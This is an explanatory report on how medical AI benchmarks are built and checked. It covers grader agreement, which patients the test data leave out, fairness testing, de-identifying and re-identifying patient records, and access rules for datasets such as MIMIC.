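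The usual remedy is to have several experts judge each case before they see the model's answer. This was difficult with the NHS records because only clinicians who already had access to the secure system holding them could take part, and the team had less than a month left.

Individual annotators also tend to overlook factual errors in medical answers that an adjudicator later confirms, according to *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026). For the same paper, experts reviewed 124 passages from another dataset, MedExpert, where a model grader had disagreed with the original annotation. Some of the errors they confirmed were trivial, but one concerned how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a needle test done during pregnancy.

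A majority vote can miss more errors than a single annotator. If three annotators each independently have a 40% chance of noticing an error, at least two will notice it only 35% of the time, but at least one will 78% of the time. An expert should therefore review anything that even one annotator flags. Few studies seem to be this careful. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people judged models' output, and found gaps in the reliability of the studies' methods.

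### How far experts agree

In NOHARM, the test built from consultations with specialists, three physicians rated each possible action on a nine-point scale without seeing each other's ratings. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they count ratings as concordant if all three fall within a three-point range.

Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as concordant, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm, which the main score weights very differently. Three physicians who agreed that an action was appropriate but chose among 7, 8 and 9 at random would always be concordant.

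A stricter, more informative measure is how often at least two of the three ratings matched and the third was within one point. This happened in 84% of cases. Random choices among 7, 8 and 9 would produce it 56% of the time, so the physicians did agree to some extent about severity. The rule that severe ratings must be unanimous also limits the effect of disagreement. An action rated 9, 9 and 8 drops to moderate, so the test reports fewer severe errors.

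Physicians agree less on HealthBench, where they judge whether a response meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians. Physicians who judged the same response on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Chance could account for much of the 77.5% agreement, because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two physicians who gave that share of positive marks at random would agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. The observed agreement covers roughly a third of the distance from 65% to 100%, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.36. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, slightly less than in the English data, but kappa was higher, at 0.51, because chance explains less of the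 agreement.

Most of the variation in physicians' marks, 81.8%, depended on neither the physician nor the criterion. Differences in overall strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4%, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points, so a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians did not cause the disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher than usual when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Test writers could reduce disagreement by supplying the missing details, but this would remove only about 3% of the variation and make the questions less like those of real users.

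### How far model graders agree

Physicians can't grade every response from every new model, so most large tests with free-text answers use language models as graders. Researchers usually check whether a grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

By that standard, graders do reasonably well. Borgohain and Mariathas report that in the original HealthBench study, agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between two physicians and between a physician and the grader. They also cite MedHELM, where agreement was 0.47 between a panel of model graders and clinicians, and 0.43 among clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The graders in *JHealthBench-L* fell slightly short on a small set of English cases, where their agreement with physicians was 0.67, compared with 0.73 among the physicians.

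This standard is easy to meet when physicians agree so little with each other. A grader can pass by agreeing with them on easy cases, even if it disagrees on the hard ones, which may include the dangerous answers that a safety test needs to find.

Model graders also disagree with each other. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five open models grade 2,849 answers to medical exam and research questions, scoring each for seven kinds of harm. Correlations between pairs of graders ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. Qwen2.5-Coder's scores for harm from false information were 0.4 times the panel's average, while Gemma 3's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were about twice the average.

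The framework takes the median of the five graders' scores and calls an answer "critical" if the median reaches 0.4 for any kind of harm. By this rule, 13.4% of the answers to MedQA questions were critical. No physician checked these classifications, and some probably overstate the danger, because the grading instructions defined scores up to 0.5 as acceptable. One of the graders, Ministral, also wrote all the answers. It was the most lenient grader, and its score equalled the median in 70.6% of cases.

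Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa say their results confirm a much lower figure, an agreement of 0.042 between model graders. This figure is a Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It comes from *Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026), in which nine models scored 120 items three times each. The items were based on videos, not medical answers, so the figure doesn't show how well graders agree on medical advice.

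The two studies also used different measures. Alpha falls when one grader is consistently harsher than another, but a correlation does not. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Ministral was the most lenient grader and Gemma 3 the strictest, yet they had the highest correlation of any pair. Their agreement on which answers were worse was weak but well above chance, and they differed on how bad those answers were. Nasser found that each model was consistent with itself, so running the same grader again would not reveal its bias.

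Other model graders agree much better than 0.042. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions, alpha between pairs of stronger models ranged from 0.72 to 0.80. That test isn't medical either. Agreement depends on the models, the task and the scoring instructions.

### Panels and narrow criteria

Test designers can respond to these findings in two main ways, by combining several graders and by replacing broad judgements with narrow criteria that leave less room for opinion.

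Panels work well when graders make different mistakes. If five graders each miss 20% of dangerous answers independently, their majority vote would miss only about 6%. But if half of each grader's misses come from a gap in medical knowledge that all five share, the majority vote would miss about 11%, and adding more graders with the same gap could not bring this below 10%.

Averaging also helps more with rankings than with single answers. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three model graders ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their agreement on individual answers was only 0.67. A buyer comparing average quality could accept that level of disagreement, but a hospital looking for the three dangerous answers in a thousand could not, because random errors don't cancel out when each answer is judged separately.

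The evidence for narrow criteria is stronger. NOHARM's grader only decides whether a response recommends a listed action fully, partly or not at all. On 1,410 such decisions, its average kappa with three physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves. Replacing the model that reviewed the grader's work with one from another company hardly changed the result. Two graders will nearly always agree on whether a response told a warfarin patient to stop taking ibuprofen, but may well disagree on whether it was "suitably cautious".

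However, narrow criteria settle only whether a response contains an action. Someone must still decide whether the action is right and how much harm omitting it would do, and NOHARM's physicians differed most on such questions of degree. Changing only the wording of criteria may not reduce disagreement much either. In HealthBench, criteria that called for a value judgement produced more disagreement, but this factor and the lengths of the criterion and response together explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

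Test designers can at least check their graders properly. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a careful design for 159 items. Three chief physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged each criterion without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's. The team scored each physician against the verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed.

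The measure of agreement was macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for criteria that a response met and the F1 score for those it did not. Unlike accuracy, macro-F1 is low for a grader that always gives the more common verdict. If responses fail 80% of the criteria, a grader that marks everything as failed is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 0.44.

The rule for accepting the grader is less strict. It passes if its score is no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. Checking fewer items widens the interval, so a poor grader is more likely to pass under the second condition.

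## Which patients and problems are missing from the data?

Even with correct reference answers and a reliable grader, a test provides little evidence of how well a model answers questions about patients who hardly appear in it. Of the 3,173 search questions in HealthSearchQA, two are recognisably about someone aged 65 or over, so a model could get both wrong and still score 99.9%.

Rajkomar and colleagues at Apple looked for such gaps in six public benchmarks of consumer health questions. Four are HealthSearchQA, MASH-QA, MedRedQA and HealthBench. The other two contain invented cases built around sleep and exercise data from Fitbit devices. The team removed 1,327 questions that seemed to come from health professionals, which left 18,707. GPT-5.2 gave each question 16 labels, including the patient's age group, the topic, the purpose of the question and the level of risk. A simpler program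 labelled the Fitbit cases.

| Patient or problem | Questions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,190 | 6.4% |
| Adults aged 65 or over | 861 | 4.6% |
| Managing a chronic condition | 1,037 | 5.5% |
| Prevention and screening | 513 | 2.7% |
| Laboratory results | 981 | 5.2% |
| Text copied from a medical record | 110 | 0.6% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 73 | 0.4% |
| Self-harm | 36 | 0.2% |

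Two physicians reviewed the labels for risk, purpose and broad topic on a small sample of 80 questions, all from HealthBench, and judged about 97% of those labels reasonable. They did not rate the age label, but Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the same age group as GPT-5.2 for 98.6% of HealthBench questions.

The other 89% of questions have the default label "adult (age unspecified)". A search such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?" gets this label whatever the age of the person who typed it, so older people may have written far more than 4.6% of the questions. But only questions that reveal the patient's age can test whether a model adjusts doses for age.

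Even the 4.6% figure overstates how well the data cover older adults. Of the 861 questions about them, 659 come from the Fitbit sets, which split each case into three or five questions. Those 659 questions therefore describe only 189 invented people, and all concern sleep or fitness. Without the Fitbit sets, older adults account for 202 of 15,436 questions, or 1.3%. Excluding these sets changes the other gaps much less; the share of questions about chronic conditions, for example, rises from 5.5% to 6.7%.

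Questions about suicidal thoughts are rare in all six benchmarks, and 62 of the 73 are forum posts from MedRedQA. HealthBench, the only one of the six with many multi-turn conversations, has nine of these questions. If a model handled all nine safely, its true failure rate could still be as high as 28%. Developers also test how models respond to suicidal thoughts outside these benchmarks, as OpenAI does with simulated users.

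Some of the imbalance comes from what test writers chose to include. HealthBench has 79 consumer questions mainly about mental health after childbirth and 79 mainly about diabetes, which is far more common.

### Clinic visits and chatbot conversations

Rajkomar and colleagues compare the benchmarks with visits to American doctors' offices, using survey figures from the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). According to NCHS's *Characteristics of Office-based Physician Visits, 2018* (2021), a chronic condition was the main reason for 39% of visits, a new problem for 24%, preventive care for 23%, care before or after surgery for 8%, and an injury for 6%. Chronic conditions are seven times as common in visits as in the benchmarks.

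Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The survey counts a visit as chronic if it is mainly about a condition that began at least three months earlier. The Apple team sorted questions by purpose, so a question from someone with diabetes counts under medication if it is about a drug's side effects and under test results if it is about a blood sugar result. If every question in those two categories came from a person with a chronic condition, the chronic share of questions would be 19.4%, and the chronic share of visits would be twice as high instead of seven times as high.

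Clinic visits are also a doubtful guide to what people ask a chatbot. Many patients with high blood pressure see a doctor regularly for a measurement and a new prescription, even when they have no questions. The survey's preventive visits include annual check-ups, well-child examinations and examinations for insurers, none of which a chatbot can carry out. The survey also excludes doctors in community health centres, and only 31.1% of eligible doctors supplied at least half of the visit records expected of them.

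Usage logs are a better guide to what people ask. Over 40% of the Copilot conversations that Costa-Gomes and colleagues analysed sought general health information, compared with 29.3% of the benchmark questions, so by this measure the benchmarks don't have too many general questions. The Copilot figure is probably too high, though, because the classifier assigned questions to the general category whenever it was unclear whether they were personal. Among conversations about a condition or its care, 18.5% concerned medicines and other treatments, 12.1% minor injuries treated at home, and 10.4% everyday routines for chronic illness.

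Logs also show needs that clinics and test writers would not notice. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* reports that ChatGPT receives nearly two million questions a week about health insurance. The six benchmarks contain 39 questions about insurance or billing.

Test builders can include a larger share of rare problems, such as suicidal crises, than appears in the logs. They can then weight the results by how often each problem occurs in the logs.

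### Reweighting a score

A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each kind of question, weighted by that kind's share of the questions. The accuracies in this example are invented, but the shares come from the six benchmarks and the American survey.

| Kind of question | Invented accuracy | Share of benchmarks | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic condition | 70% | 5.5% | 39% |
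| Prevention | 90% | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 80% | 24.2% | 24% |
| Surgery and injury | 80% | No separate category | 14% |
| General information, wellness and everything else | 95% | 67.6% | No separate category |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **89.9%** | **78.4%** |

The same model is wrong 10.1% of the time with the benchmark mix and 21.6% of the time with the visit mix. If its developer raises its accuracy on chronic conditions from 70% to 90%, the benchmark score rises by only 1.1 points, while the score for the visit mix rises by 7.8 points. A developer who watched only the benchmark score would have little reason to make this improvement.

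The size of the correction depends on the chosen mix. If chatbot users asked about chronic conditions 10% of the time, prevention 5%, new symptoms 25% and everything else 60%, the model would score 88.5%, close to its benchmark score. The visit mix is therefore weak evidence that a consumer chatbot is much worse than its score suggests. It is more relevant to a clinic that wants to use the model during appointments.

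Reweighting also magnifies chance errors. A 1,000-question test with the benchmark mix would include 55 questions about chronic conditions, so an accuracy of 70% on them would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. That margin adds less than one point of uncertainty to the benchmark score but nearly five to the score reweighted to the visit mix. Reweighting also can't estimate accuracy on kinds of questions the test leaves out.

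The mix of questions in a benchmark affects a model's score only if the model is more accurate on some kinds of question than on others. Rajkomar and colleagues didn't test any models, and they claim only that the benchmarks offer too little evidence to tell whether models do worse on the missing topics. Other studies suggest that accuracy does vary. In the NHS medication study by Normand and colleagues, the model tended to score lower for patients who were older, took more drugs or had more long-term conditions. These three measures overlap heavily, and together they explained only 10% of the variation in scores.

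### The patients behind the records

Hospital records cover older and sicker people much better than web questions do, but they leave out other patients. MIMIC-IV includes only adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit at one Boston hospital, so a test built on it can't show whether a model gives children the right dose. People with well-controlled diabetes appear only if something else brings them to hospital, so the chronic illness in these records is mostly severe or accompanied by an emergency.

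Sampling can skew a test further towards the sickest patients. Version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV has an average of 2.4 admissions per patient. If a tester picks admissions at random, a patient with ten admissions is ten times as likely to appear as a patient with one. Picking patients first and then one admission for each avoids this.

All the records in MIMIC reflect one hospital's practices, such as which drugs it stocks and when it admits patients. Researchers have built many tests on MIMIC, so good results on several of them may show only that a model can handle this hospital's records.

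The NHS records cover a whole region, Cheshire and Merseyside, instead of one hospital's patients, and 98.8% of the adults in them had at least one recorded event in general practice. The region is poorer than England as a whole. Of the adults in the data, 26.6% lived in the most deprived tenth of English neighbourhoods and 7.7% in the least deprived tenth. Poorer people are underrepresented in much medical research, so their larger share here is an advantage, although the results may not carry over to a wealthy county. The expert review covered only 277 patients. If they had the same mix as the region, about 74 came from the most deprived tenth and 21 from the least deprived, too few for a useful comparison. Like MIMIC-IV, the NHS data included no children.

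Some of the model's mistakes were specific to British healthcare. In 11 patients it applied thresholds that contradicted British guidelines, and in another 11 cases it misread a prescription record or care pathway because it lacked unwritten knowledge of how the system works. A test on Boston records would have missed these errors, and British records have the same limitation for detecting misunderstandings about American care.

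### Languages and countries

Of the 18,707 benchmark questions, 96.4% are in English, and all 682 of the others come from HealthBench. By contrast, about 55% of the Copilot conversations were in languages other than English, and only about 22% came from the United States. Malaria and tuberculosis together kill more than 1.8 million people a year, but only 39 of the benchmark questions mention malaria and 25 mention tuberculosis.

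Exam questions cover more countries, since MedQA includes questions from mainland China and Taiwan and MedMCQA comes from India. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) covers Africa with 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors in 16 countries. The set includes 3,910 multiple-choice questions by experts, most of whom were professors at African medical schools. Another 10,000 are consumer questions, which contributors wrote as if to their local doctor after reading a short scenario, such as a roommate with stomach pain. The scenarios drew on 472 conditions and complaints common in African communities.

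The team tested 30 models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o did best on the expert questions, scoring 79.3%, 8.9 points below its MedQA score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.7%, a gap of 5.6 points, and the very small Gemma 2B had a gap of 15.5 points. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters mostly scored between 40% and 60%, but a clinic with a poor internet connection may need a model small enough to run on its own computer.

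Olatunji and colleagues suggest that models trained mainly on Western text lack local knowledge. For example, the models may not know that patients in some places see a doctor only when a cancer is advanced, or that a rash looks different on dark skin. Lower scores on the African questions than on MedQA can't establish this alone, because the African questions may be harder. MedQA had also been public for years, so some models may have memorised parts of it.

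Models scored higher on questions that mentioned an African place than on the experts' questions, possibly because trainees had written most of the former. They scored lower on paediatrics, infectious diseases and obstetrics than on specialties such as kidney medicine. Scores on questions from South Africa and Nigeria differed, but this may reflect the mix of specialties in each country's questions.

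More than 60% of the expert questions in *AfriMed-QA* come from West Africa, and all the questions in the set are in English. A hospital in Ethiopia or Mozambique therefore can't assume that the set represents its patients just because it is labelled "African".

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) tested models in English and Kinyarwanda on questions that 101 community health workers in Rwanda had asked in their own work. On a five-point scale averaged over 11 measures, Gemini-2 scored 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.48. Gemini-2 beat local general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English but still better than the clinicians. So an unfamiliar setting doesn't always make a model worse than the care available there, though raters may have favoured the models for writing longer and more complete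 answers.

Test builders can also invent patients to fill a gap. *Benchmarking LLMs for global health* (Asiedu, 2025) describes a set of synthetic personas for tropical and infectious diseases. Inventing patients can quickly produce hundreds of malaria cases, but it can't show how people in a particular district describe a fever.

A test designed for a particular region also needs a standard for correct answers that suits that region. *Africa Health Check* (2025) found that models tend to choose Western treatments over traditional ones unless the prompt supplies cultural context, and it counts this as bias. The Western treatment may be the right answer for an infection that antibiotics cure, but a model that ignores a herbal remedy the patient is already taking could miss a dangerous interaction.

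### Data for fairness tests

Researchers can compare a model's performance across groups only if they know which group each patient belongs to. None of the 16 labels in the Apple analysis covers sex, ethnicity or income, so the analysis can't show whether poor patients or ethnic minorities are missing from the benchmarks. Adding such labels wouldn't help for most of the questions, because the writer never mentioned these details.

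| Source | What it shows about the patient's group | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Usually age and sex, sometimes ethnicity | The writer chose which patients get which diseases |
| Web questions | Often nothing, and rarely ethnicity or income | Too few people can be sorted into groups |
| Synthetic pairs | Whatever the writer specifies | The cases may carry the writer's stereotypes |
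| Patient records | Age and sex, and often ethnicity | Groups differ in illness and in past care |

A medical model can be unfair in two ways, and testing for each requires different data. It may give different advice to two patients who are identical except for their ethnicity. Or it may treat such patients alike but work less well for one group, for instance because that group's records are less complete.

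Matched pairs are the best test for the first problem, but the other details in a case may not be neutral. GPT-4 made nearly all its invented sarcoidosis patients Black. A model that writes both halves of a pair may similarly give the poor patient a drinking problem or the immigrant poor English, and the test would then also measure the effect of these additions. Writing one case first and changing only the stated group avoids this, though the case may still be more typical of one group than the other.

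Normand and colleagues made three copies of each real record and stated a different ethnicity in each copy. The average scores for the three groups differed by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the spread of scores was about the same in each group.

This rules out a large average effect but not a small one. The team compared the groups as if they contained different patients. Each average had a standard error of 0.013, so this comparison could miss a true difference of about 0.03, or roughly 7% of the average score. Comparing each patient's three copies with one another would have been more sensitive because it removes the differences between easy and difficult patients.

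The scoring also used the same reference answer for all three copies, but identical advice isn't always correct. For example, British guidelines recommend a different first drug for some Black patients with high blood pressure.

If doctors have diagnosed Black patients later or recorded their symptoms less fully, the model will have worse information about them. Testers can't reproduce this by adding "Black" to a White patient's record, so they need many real records from both groups. Suppose a model makes errors for 10% of one group and 13% of another. A study would need about 1,800 patients from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the second group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample would have to include about 35,000 people. Testers would need far fewer people if they selected extra patients from the smaller group.

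Reference answers taken from medical records can also hide unfairness. If doctors gave one group too little pain relief and their prescriptions are used as the correct answers, a model that repeats the pattern will score as well for that group as for others. New expert judgements, made without knowing the patient's ethnicity unless it matters medically, are a better standard.

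## Can patient records be used for testing without exposing patients?

Fairness tests may need thousands of real records from a small group of patients, and members of small groups are often the easiest to recognise. If a note describes a Somali-speaking bus driver with a rare blood disease, his neighbours may recognise him without seeing his name. Testing also creates more copies of a record. The hospital exports it, annotators read it, and an outside company's computers may process it when the model runs. Any of these copies could reach an employer or an insurer. Patients who worry about this may stop telling doctors about an addiction or an abortion, and their care will suffer.

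Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) report in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* that patients generally support research on free-text notes if hospitals are open about it and involve patients in decisions. One patient representative called the current neglect of these notes an "atrocious waste".

### Removing identifying details

The usual first step is de-identification. The American health privacy law, HIPAA, allows two methods. Under "Safe Harbor", a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, record numbers, places smaller than a state, exact dates and ages over 89. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under "expert determination", a qualified person judges that the risk of identification is very small and documents the reasons. HIPAA's privacy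 rule stops applying to data de-identified by either method, although HHS, the US health department, acknowledges that some risk remains.

Hospitals have too many notes to de-identify by hand, so software does most of it. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) tests a free tool that combines fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes and a general language model running on one workstation. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compares eight language models with purpose-built systems on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tests nine systems on 3,650 records from a group of NHS hospitals. It also reports the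 results of Altalla and colleagues (2025), who ran GPT-4 on 100 discharge summaries at the King Hussein Cancer Center in Jordan.

| Records | System | Identifiers missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes, US | Burkin's most thorough setting | 1.1% | Burkin |
| Discharge summaries, US | Burkin's most thorough setting | 4.7% | Burkin |
| Children's cancer notes, US | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.0% | Palacios and colleagues |
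| Children's cancer notes, US | Stanford TiDE | 24.1% | Palacios and colleagues |
| Scan and tissue reports, UK | Microsoft's Azure service | 5.0% | Kuo and colleagues |
| Scan and tissue reports, UK | GPT-4 with ten examples | 7.6% | Kuo and colleagues |
| Discharge summaries, Jordan | GPT-4 | 16.8% | Kuo and colleagues |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the records differ and each study counted identifiers differently. Palacios and colleagues also withheld the list of each patient's real identifiers that TiDE normally receives, so that every system had the same input.

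Similar miss rates can leave very different numbers of identifiers in the records. Burkin's tool missed 10 identifiers in 1,307 short nursing notes, but about 1,360 in 494 discharge summaries, or nearly three per summary. Both sets contained invented identifiers, so the test exposed nobody. Most of the details that software misses would not name a patient. In the British records, only 31 of the 6,901 names belonged to patients, and the rest belonged to staff.

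Other details can still help identify someone. Palacios and colleagues cite discharge data from Washington State that contained hospitals, diagnoses and doctors but no patients' names or addresses. Information in news reports was enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. In the Houston notes, 61 of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet missed were local, such as the hospital's abbreviation or the name of a building. When the team named these categories in the prompt, the model found 48 of the 61.

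The miss rates are also accurate only if human annotators found every identifier. In Houston, the language models removed 414 details that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and confirmed that all were identifying. If the other 365 were too, the annotators had missed about 7% of the identifiers. Kuo and colleagues had two clinicians mark the same records, and whenever the two disagreed, one of them had overlooked something.

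### How de-identification changes a test

A tool that removes more identifiers usually removes more ordinary text. The most thorough setting of Burkin's tool missed only 10 identifiers in the nursing notes, but nearly half of the passages it removed identified nobody. Kuo and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, given few or no examples, sometimes deleted the diagnosis. The small model Gemma 7B added false medical history, including an injury a month earlier. A test built on such text could mark a model wrong for an error that the de-identification tool introduced. Burkin's tool avoids invented text by using the language model only to list the identifiers, which ordinary software then finds and replaces.

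Removing identifying details can make notes less useful for testing, even when it is done correctly. In MIMIC-IV's notes, the same blank replaces every name, date and place, so a model may read that a patient should see "___" on "___". Burkin wrote rules to work out from the context what kind of detail each blank had replaced, but in one half of his sample, 41% of the blanks matched no rule. He read 100 of these, and all had replaced names.

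De-identification can remove details that a model needs to answer correctly. *Using Large Language Models to Annotate Complex Cases of Social Determinants* tested how well GPT-4 could find signs of unstable housing in 539 patient notes. The model found fewer cases in de-identified copies than in the originals, even when the copies kept the real dates. The name of a shelter, which de-identification removes, may be the only sign that a patient is homeless. A hospital that tests a model on de-identified notes may therefore underestimate how well the model would do on the originals.

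Software can instead replace each identifier with an invented one of the same kind. The text then reads naturally, and any real name the software missed is hard to tell from the invented ones around it. But a careless replacement can change the note's medical meaning. For example, changing "returned from Lagos" to "returned from Oslo" removes a clue to malaria.

### Recognising patients without their names

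Even after every identifier is removed, a note still describes the patient's life and care. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a language model could narrow down whom a de-identified note described, using 222,949 notes from a New York hospital. The model inferred the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. In the most successful setting, it led to the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the best rate from simple guessing (0.0091%).

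Jiang and colleagues calculate that this rate would expose about 170 people in a collection the size of MIMIC-IV. This figure overstates the danger in one respect, because an attacker would make some 50,000 guesses and could not tell which 170 or so were correct. The study also assumed that the attacker had a list of all the hospital's patients. However, the model was tiny by current standards, and someone looking for a particular colleague or relative would know far more about them than their sex and neighbourhood.

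Ford and colleagues consider the risk very low when de-identified notes stay in a secure system. They cite a review that found only six published attempts to re-identify people in health data, none of them involving clinical text. In the one attempt on data that met a recognised standard, the success rate was 13 in 100,000. They also cite a study that found no case of harm to a patient after more than 90 million American health records were leaked or hacked between 2019 and 2021. Most of those records came from ordinary hospital systems and email, not from de-identified research data, so the study probably found no harm because such harm is hard to trace.

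Their estimate multiplies the probabilities that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it as real, and that an attacker gets access to the text. They put the first at 1% to 3% and the other two near zero. But the first figure applies to a single identifier. If a note has 50 identifiers and the software misses each with an independent probability of 1%, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The low overall risk therefore depends mainly on replacing identifiers with invented ones and controlling access to the text, and it doesn't apply to notes posted online. Some of those who made the estimate also come from organisations that run secure systems of this kind.

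### Who may use the records, and with which models

According to the MIMIC website, applicants for access take a course on research with human subjects, and students must name a supervisor as a reference. Applicants then sign an agreement with PhysioNet, the MIT-run service that distributes the data, promising not to try to identify anyone, not to share access, to use the data only for research, and to report any identifying details they find. In June 2026, PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) warned of significant approval delays due to staffing changes. Since July 2025, PhysioNet has also blocked users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from certain datasets because of US rules on sensitive data.

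The ban on sharing covers companies that run language models. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested that researchers use Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and opt out of human review. Its current guidance, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), strongly recommends running models locally and no longer suggests a particular service. Researchers who use an outside service must make sure that it keeps no data, doesn't train on the records and lets no employee read them. The guidance also warns that a promise of "zero data retention" may not cover internal logs.

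The notice is hard to apply because it repeats the agreement's ban on sending data to outside services and then gives conditions for doing so. A cautious team will test only models it can run itself. Tests built from MIMIC carry the same restrictions. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tells researchers to treat any derived dataset or model as sensitive and to share it only through PhysioNet, under the original agreement.

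European law is stricter about what counts as anonymous. Ford and colleagues explain that de-identified records generally remain personal data in the EU and the UK, because a dated sequence of illnesses and treatments may be unique to one person. Researchers still need a lawful basis and safeguards to use them. The law exempts data only when people are unlikely to be identified from it by any reasonable means.

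The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will add a common procedure for using patient records for permitted purposes, including testing AI systems. Researchers will apply to a national body for a permit, analyse the records in a secure system and take out only anonymous results. Most of these rules are due to apply from March 2029, and until then researchers have to follow national procedures.

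### Bringing the model to the records

Once a researcher has downloaded MIMIC, PhysioNet depends largely on their honesty. A trusted research environment gives the data holder more control. Ford and colleagues compare it to a reference library, where readers can use the books but can't take them home. Approved researchers log in to a secure system, see only the data their project needs, and can't bring in other datasets to match against it. Staff check the results before researchers can take them out of the system. At one such system, run by a mental health trust in south London, a patient-led committee reviews every application.

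Normand and colleagues ran their NHS medication study in this kind of environment, which limits the models researchers can test. They can copy in an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b if the environment's computers are powerful enough. To test closed models such as Claude and Gemini, they would need the operator to approve a connection to outside computers. The NHS results therefore don't show how often the leading closed models would make the same mistakes. Access also lasted only from June to November 2025, so testing a newer model on the same patients would require fresh approval.

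A hospital testing models on its own records can choose from more models. Palacios and colleagues ran Claude on identifiable notes through Amazon's cloud, under a contract that bars Amazon from keeping the notes or training on them. HIPAA lets hospitals use outside companies in this way. Hospitals with good lawyers and a large cloud account can therefore test the strongest closed models more easily than independent researchers can.

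Federated testing extends the same idea to several hospitals. With MedPerf, an open platform, each hospital runs the model on its own records and sends back only the scores. Suppose a model makes dangerous errors for 2 of 400 patients at one hospital, 9 of 300 at a second and 1 of 300 at a third. The overall rate is 1.2%, but the rate at the second hospital is 3%. A test at either of the other two would have missed this.

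The hospitals must first agree on what counts as an error. This is easier for the outline of a tumour on a scan than for free-text advice, and MedPerf's early uses were in medical imaging. Each hospital also needs a local grader, because a model's answers may repeat details from the records. Even scores can expose a patient. If a hospital has only one patient with a certain rare disease and reports one error for that disease, everyone who knows that patient learns something about their care. Organisers can prevent this by withholding results for very small groups.

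### Synthetic copies of real records

A hospital could also share synthetic records that a model has generated from real ones. These protect patients only if the model doesn't copy identifying details from the real records. *Robust Privacy Amidst Innovation with Large Language Models Through a Critical Assessment* (2024) found that language models easily reused place names in their synthetic notes. Record numbers and device numbers could also reappear in full.

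Finding less obvious leaks requires a membership test. The tester takes some records that went into the generator and an equal number of similar ones that did not, then tries to tell them apart using the synthetic data. If the tester is right only half the time, the test has detected no leak. The test measures whether an outsider could tell that someone's record was used, not whether they could reconstruct it. Knowing that a record was used can still be sensitive, for example if all the records came from an HIV clinic.

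Suppose the tester flags 60% of the records that were used and 40% of those that were not, an accuracy of 60%. In a city of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the original data, the same test would flag 600 of those 1,000 and 39,600 others. Only 1.5% of the flagged people would have been in the data, so an attacker would learn very little about most of them.

Average accuracy can also hide serious exposure. If a test identifies 10 of the 1,000 used records with certainty and flags no others, its accuracy is 50.5%, barely better than chance, but those 10 patients, who are likely to have unusual histories, are fully exposed. Testers should therefore report how many records they can identify with almost no false alarms, as well as the average accuracy.

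*De-identification is not enough* found that de-identifying real notes did not prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Synthetic notes that were nearly as useful as real ones carried similar privacy risks. It is safer to use synthetic records to build and debug a test, then run the test on real records in a secure environment. The synthetic records can be crude because their scores aren't used to judge the model.

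### Testing a model for memorised patients

A medical model trained on patient records may repeat parts of them to its users. Aljohani and colleagues cite evidence that models adapted to medicine, such as Medalpaca, can retain sensitive data from that training.

Asking a model about patients isn't enough to show whether it repeats their records. If it replies that a woman called Maria Lopez has diabetes, it may be repeating a record or combining a common name with a common disease. Even an answer that matches a real record may not be copied from it. A model that correctly adds metformin to a diabetic patient's drug list has probably learned that many people with diabetes take it.

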